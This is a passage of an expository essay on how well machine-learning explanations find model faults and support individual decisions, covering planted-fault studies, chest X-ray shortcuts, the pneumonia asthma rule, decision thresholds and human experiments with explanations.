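Unlike the researchers in the husky and newsgroup experiments, a hospital inspecting a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault or where to look for one. Researchers study this situation by training a model with a deliberate fault and checking whether its explanations reveal the fault.

### Faults in the data, the model and the inputs

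*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives in use. The paper tests 15 feature attribution methods on image classifiers. LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to query the model, while the other 13 use the network's internals.

| Where the fault was | What the researchers did | Did attributions reveal it? |
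|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Yes |
| Training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the images | No |
| Model | Reset a trained network's weights, layer by layer | Not with several methods that use the internals |
| Inputs in use | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other subjects | Not reliably by eye |

The bird and dog classifier labelled 97% of bare backgrounds correctly, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. The researchers compared its attributions for images containing an animal with those for the same backgrounds alone, using an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones almost 0. LIME scored 0.88 and Kernel SHAP 0.78.

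Attributions hardly revealed wrong labels. The attribution for a mislabelled training image had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99 to the one from a model trained with the right label. An attribution shows where in the image the model's evidence is, and labelling a dog as a bird doesn't change where the dog is in the image.

Resetting the weights exposed a defect in some explanation methods. Guided backpropagation and several related methods pass the output back through the network under modified rules, and the pictures they produced barely changed when the upper layers were made random. LIME and Kernel SHAP avoid this defect because they work from the model's outputs, which change with the weights. For the clothing pictures, attributions from the wrong model could look like those from the right one, even though the two ranked the pixels very differently.

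Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. Participants rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions. With the three attribution methods, the classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, yet some still recommended the model.

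### A planted signal, with and without a warning

The background test was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew to look at the background. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated faults that the inspector suspects from those the inspector does not.

They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. For the faulty versions, they added a signal to the training images of one class. It was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each model relied on the signal:

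score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. The score is the share of images the model had assigned to other classes that it reassigns to j when the signal is added. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The study covered three kinds of explanation, all of which need access to the model's internals. The first was feature attribution, using four gradient-based methods. The second was TCAV, in which the inspector collects example images of a concept, such as a wrist bone or a hospital tag, and measures how strongly the model's output for a class responds to that concept. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. The study did not include LIME or Kernel SHAP, so its results are only indirect evidence about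 them.

The researchers again measured visual similarity for the attribution methods. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods on hand X-rays.

| Attributions compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, against a map marking only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
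| Faulty model against sound model, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty model against sound model, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

An inspector who suspects that the model relies on the tag can generate explanations for some tagged images and will see the tag highlighted. This fails for blur, even when the inspector suspects it. The attributions barely matched a map marking only the blurred area. In the 2020 tests, however, the attributions did highlight backgrounds of sky and bamboo.

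An inspector who suspects nothing may look only at ordinary images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not help such a person detect a fault. The similarity scores support this less strongly than they may appear to, because for three of the four methods the faulty and sound models' attributions resembled each other only weakly. But an inspector normally has no sound model for comparison, and attributions on an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag.

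The attributions also raised false alarms, marking the tag on tagged images even for sound models that ignored it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound model's attributions matched the tag-only map slightly better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

TCAV raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, though not the blur, but it tests only the concepts the inspector supplies. When the researchers tested only the bones a radiologist would examine, they could not tell the faulty models from the sound ones. They also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes these as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

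The ranking of training images could even falsely reassure an inspector. In a good model, the training images that most influence a prediction should mostly belong to the same class as the image being classified, but this share rose in the faulty models. To find the fault, an inspector would have to choose a tagged image and then notice that the top-ranked images also had tags.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The attribution method in this part of the study was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The table gives median ratings.

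| Model | Warned? | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influential images | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | no | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Faulty | no | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound | yes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty | yes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a committee that is unsure may still approve the model. Even among people who had a warning, only those using TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below 3.

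Once somebody suspects a particular signal, the score that the researchers used to sort their models is a simpler test than any of the explanations. An inspector pastes the tag onto a hundred images and counts how many predictions change, which requires no access to the model's internals. An explanation could still help by leading somebody to suspect the signal in the first place.

### Highlighting that hardly depends on what the model learned

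Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, present the strongest recent evidence that attributions are a poor way to discover unsuspected faults. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to distinguish them. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it did not help. In the third, it was absent from the training images.

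The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers applied five attribution methods, all of which use the networks' internals, and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been useful or useless as a clue in training explained 2% or 3%.

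Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most importance. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also highlighted it. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed much the same. But adding the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based relative of Kernel SHAP, gave to that area. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever stands out in the picture.

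Some of the highlighting may still have been accurate, because watermarks did affect the output of the networks trained without them. The AUC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark. The researchers also ignored the sign of each attribution, which might have distinguished a clue for "dog" from a disturbance. Even so, an inspector who sees a highlighted watermark cannot conclude from it that the model learned a shortcut. Earlier demonstrations in which an attribution highlighted a watermark did not include a comparison with a model whose training data gave no reason to use it.

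### The chest X-ray models

Real cases are harder to judge than planted ones, because nobody has a list of the faults. In 2020, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, became suspicious because of how these teams had obtained their data. The images of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources would identify the disease perfectly.

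The researchers trained a network of the same kind on 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital and 408 images of COVID-19 patients, collected largely from figures in publications. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain, and simpler models lost as much. A network trained on the Spanish data, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

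The outside data showed that something was wrong, but not what. To find out, the team used saliency maps, which draw attributions over the image and in this case required the network's gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added by publishers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

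The team then tested these suspected features by editing images, which requires only querying the model. When they swapped the side markers between images of an infected patient and an uninfected one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving one patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

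DeGrave and colleagues used another tool that does not depend on the classifier's internals. They trained a separate pair of networks to turn X-rays of uninfected patients into convincing X-rays of infected ones, and vice versa. These altered images work like counterfactual explanations, and the classifier reliably gave them the opposite label. The changes included cloudier lungs, which are a real sign of the disease, and also different side markers and image borders.

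Testing on external data alone would have exposed this model's poor performance but understated the problem. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the Spanish data too, so some of the accuracy the model kept there could also have come from a shortcut. The team concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from signs of disease. This case is good evidence that explanations can identify specific possible shortcuts, although the team was already looking for shortcuts and confirmed them by experiment.

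### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the network on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

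The reason was that another, less accurate model, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Nobody had been looking for this pattern. The doctors on the project thought it was real, because hospitals often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would deprive them of the care that had lowered their risk.

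The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used data about 14,199 of the patients to train a new kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846, and it showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) adds heart disease to the list.

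Testing the model on data from other hospitals would probably not have exposed the asthma fault. If those hospitals also treated asthmatics aggressively, the pattern would hold there and the model would score well. Its predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, and dangerous only if a hospital used them to decide who should receive that care. Caruana points out that the same model might suit an insurer that wants to forecast deaths.

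This is a success for readable models rather than for explanations of black boxes, because no one explained the neural network. But querying the network would have been enough to find the pattern. The data had 46 features with familiar names, and an inspector could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in patients' records, compared the predicted risks, and done the same for the other 45. A doctor would have to read the results, but nobody would need to suspect a fault beforehand. Such a survey is impossible with X-rays, where the features are pixels and nobody has a complete list of the things they might depict.

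### Better ways to find suspects

Several newer methods try to produce such a list for images, sound and text. The most direct evidence for them comes from Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They extracted the parts of recordings that best explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe each part in words, and had a language model list the recurring descriptions for a person to read. In tests with and without spurious correlations in the training data, the method reliably uncovered the learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. The reader did not have to suspect laughter beforehand, but the method only works if the shortcut involves something a caption would mention.

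Collecting many explanations also helps with images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a single explanation may not show a shortcut even when the model uses it consistently. It adds up saliency over named regions of many images, and in its experiments this revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanations built from network internals to find shortcuts in models trained without labels, and reports that they are widespread.

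An example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that images without the signal can still be useful to an inspector. A classifier trained with an artificial marker was right 98% of the time on marked images and 63% on clean ones. On clean images, the peak of Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a network's internal layers, still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. An inspector might well wonder why the heat map highlighted an empty spot, though a marker whose position varied between images would leave no such spot.

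*UNMASK* (2026) searches the training data, rather than explanations, for patterns that a classifier might wrongly rely on. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns that the task does not require, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. The method then uses edited copies of the texts to check whether the classifier depends on the pattern. Proposing a pattern is therefore a separate step from testing it, much as it was in DeGrave and colleagues' work with X-rays.

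Explanations have a better record of repairing known faults than of finding new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. But many of the methods require knowing which training images contain the spurious feature. SpRAy, which tries to identify these images by clustering attribution maps, worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation.

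### When a clean explanation is evidence

An explanation that shows nothing odd supports a model only to the extent that a faulty model would have looked different. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(fault | clean) = P(fault) · P(clean | fault) / P(clean)

Suppose that 20% of similar models rely on some shortcut. If explanations look clean for 90% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to 18%. If the 20% instead refers to one particular shortcut, such as a hospital tag, the inspector can explain tagged images. With a method that misses only 5% of the models that use the tag, a clean result lowers the probability of that shortcut to about 1%, but barely changes the chance of any other fault. Fidelity checks don't change this, because even a perfectly accurate explanation of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag that isn't in the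 image.

An inspector can estimate these rates by planting the suspected fault in a copy of the model and repeating the inspection on both versions, preferably with inspectors who don't know which is which. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses this design, with the language model GPT-6 Astra as the inspector. GPT-6 Astra could query the clinical models but not see their weights. The flawed versions returned output in the same format as the clean ones, and a program flagged any attempt to look inside the tool instead of querying it.

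The evidence supports counting a clean explanation, meaning one that shows no fault, in a model's favour only under narrow conditions. The inspector must have named a fault, and the explanation counts only with respect to that fault. It must cover inputs that contain the suspected signal and explain the output that the signal would favour. The method must also have exposed the same fault in a model known to have it, without indicating it in a sound model. If the inspector can add or remove the signal directly, the effect on the model's output is better evidence than the explanation. When nobody has named a fault, a clean explanation is not a reason to approve the model.

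## What an explanation can tell a user about a single prediction

Once a committee has approved a model, a doctor still has to decide whether to act on each prediction. That decision depends on how likely the patient is to have the disease and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An explanation is useful here only if it leads to a better decision about that patient.

### The probability at which acting pays

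Suppose a treatment does 4 units of good to a patient who has the disease and 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains 4p and costs 1 − p on average. The doctor should therefore treat if 4p is greater than 1 − p, which is true whenever p is above 0.2. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the general formula, which comes from Pauker and Kassirer:

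p_t = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The threshold depends on the patient's values as well as the treatment. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, H is 2 and the threshold rises to one third. The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a patient's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

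With a threshold of 0.2, it can be right to treat a patient who is probably healthy. Among 1,000 patients with a calibrated score of 0.30, 300 have the disease and 700 don't, so treating them all gains 1,200 units and loses 700. A model that output only "disease" or "no disease", with a cut-off at 0.5, would label them all "no disease". At a score of 0.10, treating all 1,000 would gain 400 units and lose 900.

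*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that if the doctor knows nothing about the patients except this score, the best possible rule is to compare it with the threshold. An explanation can improve on that rule only if it helps the doctor tell the 300 patients who have the disease from the 700 who don't.

The rule requires good calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models that predict cardiovascular disease over ten years. The models rank patients about equally well (AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776), but the second overestimates the risk. At a threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second 206. A hospital can check its own model for this fault. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*,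 shows that acting on a model is better than treating nobody exactly when the disease rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody exactly when the rate among the other patients is below the threshold.

### When the user knows something that the score leaves out

Doctors have usually examined the patient and formed their own suspicion, and a calibrated score may then not be enough. In this example, the model gives each of 800 patients a score of 0.30 or 0.10, and the doctor either suspects the disease or doesn't.

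| Score | Doctor suspects disease | Patients | With disease | Share | Net gain from treating all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | yes | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | −25 |
| 0.30 | no | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | +125 |
| 0.10 | yes | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | +50 |
| 0.10 | no | 500 | 30 | 0.06 | −350 |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients with a score of 0.30 have the disease, and so do 60 of the 600 with a score of 0.10. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because the disease is more common among the patients the doctor suspects of having it (22.5%) than among the others (12.5%). But the disease is rarer among patients who have both a high score and the doctor's suspicion than among those who have only one of the two. This could happen if some harmless condition both raises the score and makes the doctor suspicious.

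Following the score alone gains 100 units. The best rule gains 175, but it requires the doctor to treat suspected patients with a low score but not those with a high score, which hardly anyone would think of doing. If a higher score or a stronger suspicion must never count against treatment, the best rule is to treat every patient who has a high score or is suspected, which gains 150.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the score is perfectly calibrated but no rule of the sensible kind is optimal. They propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the software would first ask for the doctor's opinion and then show 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 or 0.06, which the doctor could compare with 0.2. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people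 played an online card game with a model's help. They did better when the model's confidence was better aligned with their own, and this kind of recalibration improved both the alignment and the results. A better probability can therefore give users some of the help they expect from explanations.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues prove the earlier point that an explanation tells a perfectly rational decision-maker nothing new. Their ideal reasoner knows how often each outcome occurs with every combination of features, prediction and explanation, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, the reasoner's average payoff is

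R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

where s is the true state, such as disease or no disease, a is the action and u is the payoff. Let X be the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from them. Proposition 1 is that the explanation adds nothing for a reasoner who already has the other two:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses the fact that the software computes the explanation without looking at the true state. The ideal reasoner could do the same calculation, so the explanation leaves the probability of each state unchanged:

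P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

If the probabilities stay the same, so do the best action and its expected payoff. Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without learning anything more about the state, the new piece cannot be worth more than the original in any decision. The reasoner can add the explanation by computing it and remove it by ignoring it, so the information is worth the same with or without the explanation. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because the random numbers are unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

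By the same reasoning, the prediction is also useless to an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs. Predictions can still be useful to doctors, who are not ideal reasoners. But anyone who proposes an explanation should be able to say how its users fall short of the ideal reasoner.

### What real users can gain

A loan officer may fall short of an ideal reasoner in several ways at once. The lender refused the applicant with a score of 0.70 because of a late payment and high debt. The officer has a letter from the applicant's bank confirming that the late payment is a clerical error, but the model's inputs don't include it. Without the late payment, the score should be 0.20, and the lender should approve the loan. An ideal reasoner would know this immediately, but the officer doesn't know how the model works and so can't tell whether the error matters.

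If an explanation lists the late payment among the reasons, the officer learns that it may matter, and from an anchor of "late payment and high debt" the officer learns that it does. But a feature attribution is a poor way to work out the corrected score. LIME with a very narrow kernel gave the late payment a weight of 0.50, and subtracting this from 0.70 gives the right answer, 0.20. The three versions of its Shapley value were 0.35, 0.2125 and 0.10, which give wrong scores of 0.35, 0.4875 and 0.60. At 0.60, the officer would uphold the refusal. It is safer to correct the record and query the model again. Before that, the officer can use the explanation to choose which entries in a long file to check.

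In Allegheny County in the United States, workers on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether a call needs an investigation. A technical fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the true values, so some calls got the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

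These workers had no explanations, but they had the phone call and the correct records, and they had learned to make the decision before the model was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but that workers might also have trusted this summary and stopped looking at the original records, which would have made the errors harder to catch.

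Users may also miss some of the information in the features. Guo and colleagues describe a person who perceives a case imprecisely, as a doctor might with a complicated X-ray. If it is easier to learn how explanations relate to the disease than how X-rays do, the explanation can bring this person closer to the right probability. They also describe a person who has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. This person can compare the explanation with their own reasoning to judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and follow it more often when it probably is.

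All of this requires the user to know something about the task. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sport. But it cannot tell whether the association is correct, so the explanation does not help it spot the model's mistakes. A person can contribute two kinds of knowledge that the alien lacks. One is about which features are relevant, such as the belief that a defendant's race should not affect a prediction of reoffending. The other is about the direction of a feature's effect, such as the belief that more education should lower the predicted risk.

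### Three values of an explanation

Since the benefit depends on the user, a property of the explanation alone can't measure it. Guo and colleagues instead define three values, all in units of the decision's payoff:

- The *theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the best average payoff with no information about the individual case. It is the most that anyone could gain by using everything the features contain.
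- The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It is what the features could still add for an ideal reasoner who knew only those decisions.
- The *behavioural value* is the average payoff that people achieve with the explanation minus what they achieve without it.

In the example with 800 patients, 15% have the disease. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so someone with no information about individual patients should treat nobody and gain nothing. Suppose that the score and the doctor's suspicion together capture everything relevant in the patients' records. The theoretic value is then 175 units. If doctors who see the score already treat whenever either the score or their own suspicion indicates disease, they gain 150 units, which leaves a human-complementary value of 25. If a trial showed that explanations raised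 the gain from 150 to 160, the behavioural value would be 10, which is small compared with 175 but is 40% of what the doctors had left to gain.

An organisation can estimate these values before it puts an explanation to use:

1. Define the possible states and actions and the payoff of each combination, and collect past cases with known outcomes.
2. Estimate the theoretic value. With images or text, every case is unique, so a naive estimate would make the ideal reasoner look infallible. To avoid this, group similar cases into clusters, estimate the outcome rates on one part of the data and check the payoff on the rest. If the value is small compared with R(∅), there is little for any explanation to improve.
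3. Have people decide a sample of cases with the prediction but without the explanation, and estimate the human-complementary value. Also test whether adding their decisions to the model's features would improve an ideal reasoner's payoff. If it would, people know things that the model doesn't, and the upper limit has to include that knowledge.
4. Randomly assign people to decide with or without the explanation, estimate the behavioural value, and compare it with the other two.

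Guo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the decision whether to do a biopsy based on a chest X-ray. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one is worth 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information. They also measured how much the explanations reveal on their own, R(Z) − R(∅). Showing a similar X-ray revealed more than LIME or SHAP did, but every method fell far short of the theoretic value, and none added much to the doctors' decisions. The researchers generated these decisions by applying rules to radiologists' reports, rather than recording real ones.

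The theoretic value depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for a careful explanation and for randomly highlighted words. A high value means that decisions could improve, but only an experiment with people can show whether a particular explanation improves them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two human studies and found that explanations had improved decisions in one but hardly at all in the other.

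### Whether users must be able to verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a way through and draws the path as its explanation. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check whether the drawn one runs through a wall. The person can accept the answers that pass and work only on the mazes where the model's path fails. This can produce synergy even if the model is less accurate than the person.

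The question determines what an explanation must show for a person to verify the model's answer. If the model's path through a maze crosses a wall, the person knows that the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the path to one of them does little to show that it is the closest. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the model drew the shortest path to each of the three.

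Feature attributions rarely let a user check whether a prediction is correct. A list of the facts that raised a loan applicant's default score doesn't show whether the applicant will default. Nothing the lender could display today would settle that, because outcomes in such tasks depend partly on events that neither the model nor the user can foresee.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 experimental results. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no synergy. In five, all from maze and question-answering tasks, the explanations allowed verification and there was synergy. In the other three, there was synergy without verification, but people also achieved it with only the predictions and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The kind of task may also explain part of the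 difference, because people can check the answers in mazes and question answering, unlike predictions of crime or default.

On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters little for a single decision, because valid reasoning supports the prediction even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness still matters to a developer looking for faults and to a user who wants to learn over time what the model can do.

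Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the true state, and that information can be useful without revealing it. A notice that the model is often wrong about a certain kind of patient does not verify any prediction, but it can lead a doctor to give more weight to the examination. Similarly, the explanation of the loan refusal leads the officer to check the payment record, which exposes the mistake, even though the explanation does not verify that the applicant will default.

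The reply shows that an explanation can in principle help a user who can't verify the answer with it, but not that this happens often in practice. Most of the results that Fok and Weld collected support their view that it doesn't. The two positions also rest on different standards, because an explanation can have behavioural value, by improving a person's decisions, without producing synergy. The disagreement suggests a practical test for choosing an explanation, which is whether the user can do something with it that bears on the answer, such as tracing a path, looking up a source or correcting a record.

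### The simulated test of trust in single predictions

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether LIME could help people decide which predictions to trust. They trained several types of classifier on the book and DVD reviews and randomly labeled 25% of the features untrustworthy, to stand in for features like message headers or leaked data. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it, and trustworthy otherwise.

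The simulated user saw an explanation of up to ten features and recognised every untrustworthy one. With LIME, the user removed those features from the linear surrogate and distrusted the classifier's prediction if the surrogate's prediction changed. The researchers compared the user's verdicts with the true labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. Averaged over 100 runs, LIME scored higher than the three other methods for every classifier on both sets of reviews.

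Two of those methods were at a disadvantage because they don't estimate how much a feature contributes. One picked features at random, and the other removed features one at a time until the prediction changed. Without those estimates, the simulated user had to follow a stricter rule, so it distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy feature appeared in its explanation. With ten randomly chosen features, this would happen about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The remaining method, which used gradients of a global approximation to the classifier, is a fairer comparison because the user could apply the same rule as with LIME.

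The test relies on users knowing which features not to trust. This is reasonable for a patient ID, but much less so for a word that is only slightly misleading or a sensible feature with too much weight. A prediction also counts as untrustworthy if it depends on the marked features and trustworthy if it doesn't, whether or not it is correct. The results therefore show that LIME can reveal when a prediction depends on features the user already distrusts. They don't show that it can help a doctor tell whether a patient is ill, which the doctor needs to know to decide on a treatment.

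### Good reasons for wrong predictions and bad reasons for right ones

A prediction can be wrong even when its explanation seems sensible. In "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", an image classifier gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME attributed the first answer to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this a reason to trust the classifier more, because the mistake was understandable. That may be right as a judgement about the model, but the explanation would mislead someone who had to act on this prediction.

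Fok and Weld describe the same problem with film reviews. A model classifies a review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader cannot learn this from the highlights, because they direct attention to the evidence that led to the wrong prediction.

The husky classifier shows the reverse. In the experiment, it labelled five of the ten photographs "wolf" because of snow in the background, and four of those labels were right. A user who changed all five to "husky" because snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf would cut the number of correct answers from eight to five. A committee should reject this classifier, yet on photographs like these a user who cannot see the animal should follow it. A user who can see the animal may do better by identifying it unaided, but then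 the explanation has saved no work.

A sound reason can also look bad to a user who doesn't know the data. Chen and colleagues mention a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The fake reviews came from crowd workers whom researchers had asked to write about hotels in Chicago. People who invent a visit tend to name the city instead of a particular street or neighbourhood, so the word was a useful clue in that collection.

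A doctor should be much more willing to let a strange explanation change the decision when the score is close to the threshold. At a score of 0.30, the odds of disease are 3 to 7, and at the threshold of 0.2 they are 1 to 4. The explanation would justify withholding treatment only if it were more than 1.7 times as common among healthy patients with that score as among ill ones. At a score of 0.90, it would have to be more than 36 times as common.

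Users rarely know these ratios, and how odd a reason seems is a poor guide to them. A model's supplier can estimate them from past cases and show them with the explanation. For the hotel reviews, Chen and colleagues suggest simply reporting how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important feature. If that figure were 90%, a reader would have good grounds to accept the prediction, however strange the reason looked.

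## What happened when people decided with and without explanations

To measure what an explanation adds to people's decisions, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. A comparison with people who get no help at all combines two effects:

gain over no help = (prediction alone − no help) + (prediction with explanation − prediction alone)

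Only the difference between people who see a model's predictions and people who also see explanations is due to the explanations. A hospital that has approved a model needs to know this difference, because its doctors will see the predictions either way.

The model's own accuracy also matters. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's results. In all eight, the model would have done better alone. For example, people predicting the risk of hypoxaemia (a lack of oxygen in the blood) reached an AUC of 0.66 unaided and 0.78 with help, while the model alone reached 0.81. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

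### Spotting fake reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell real reviews of Chicago hotels from invented ones. People are very bad at this. A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, got 87% of the 320 test reviews right. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

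The main explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier. A darker shade meant a larger weight, but the colour did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Another version showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

| What participants saw with the review | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
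| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
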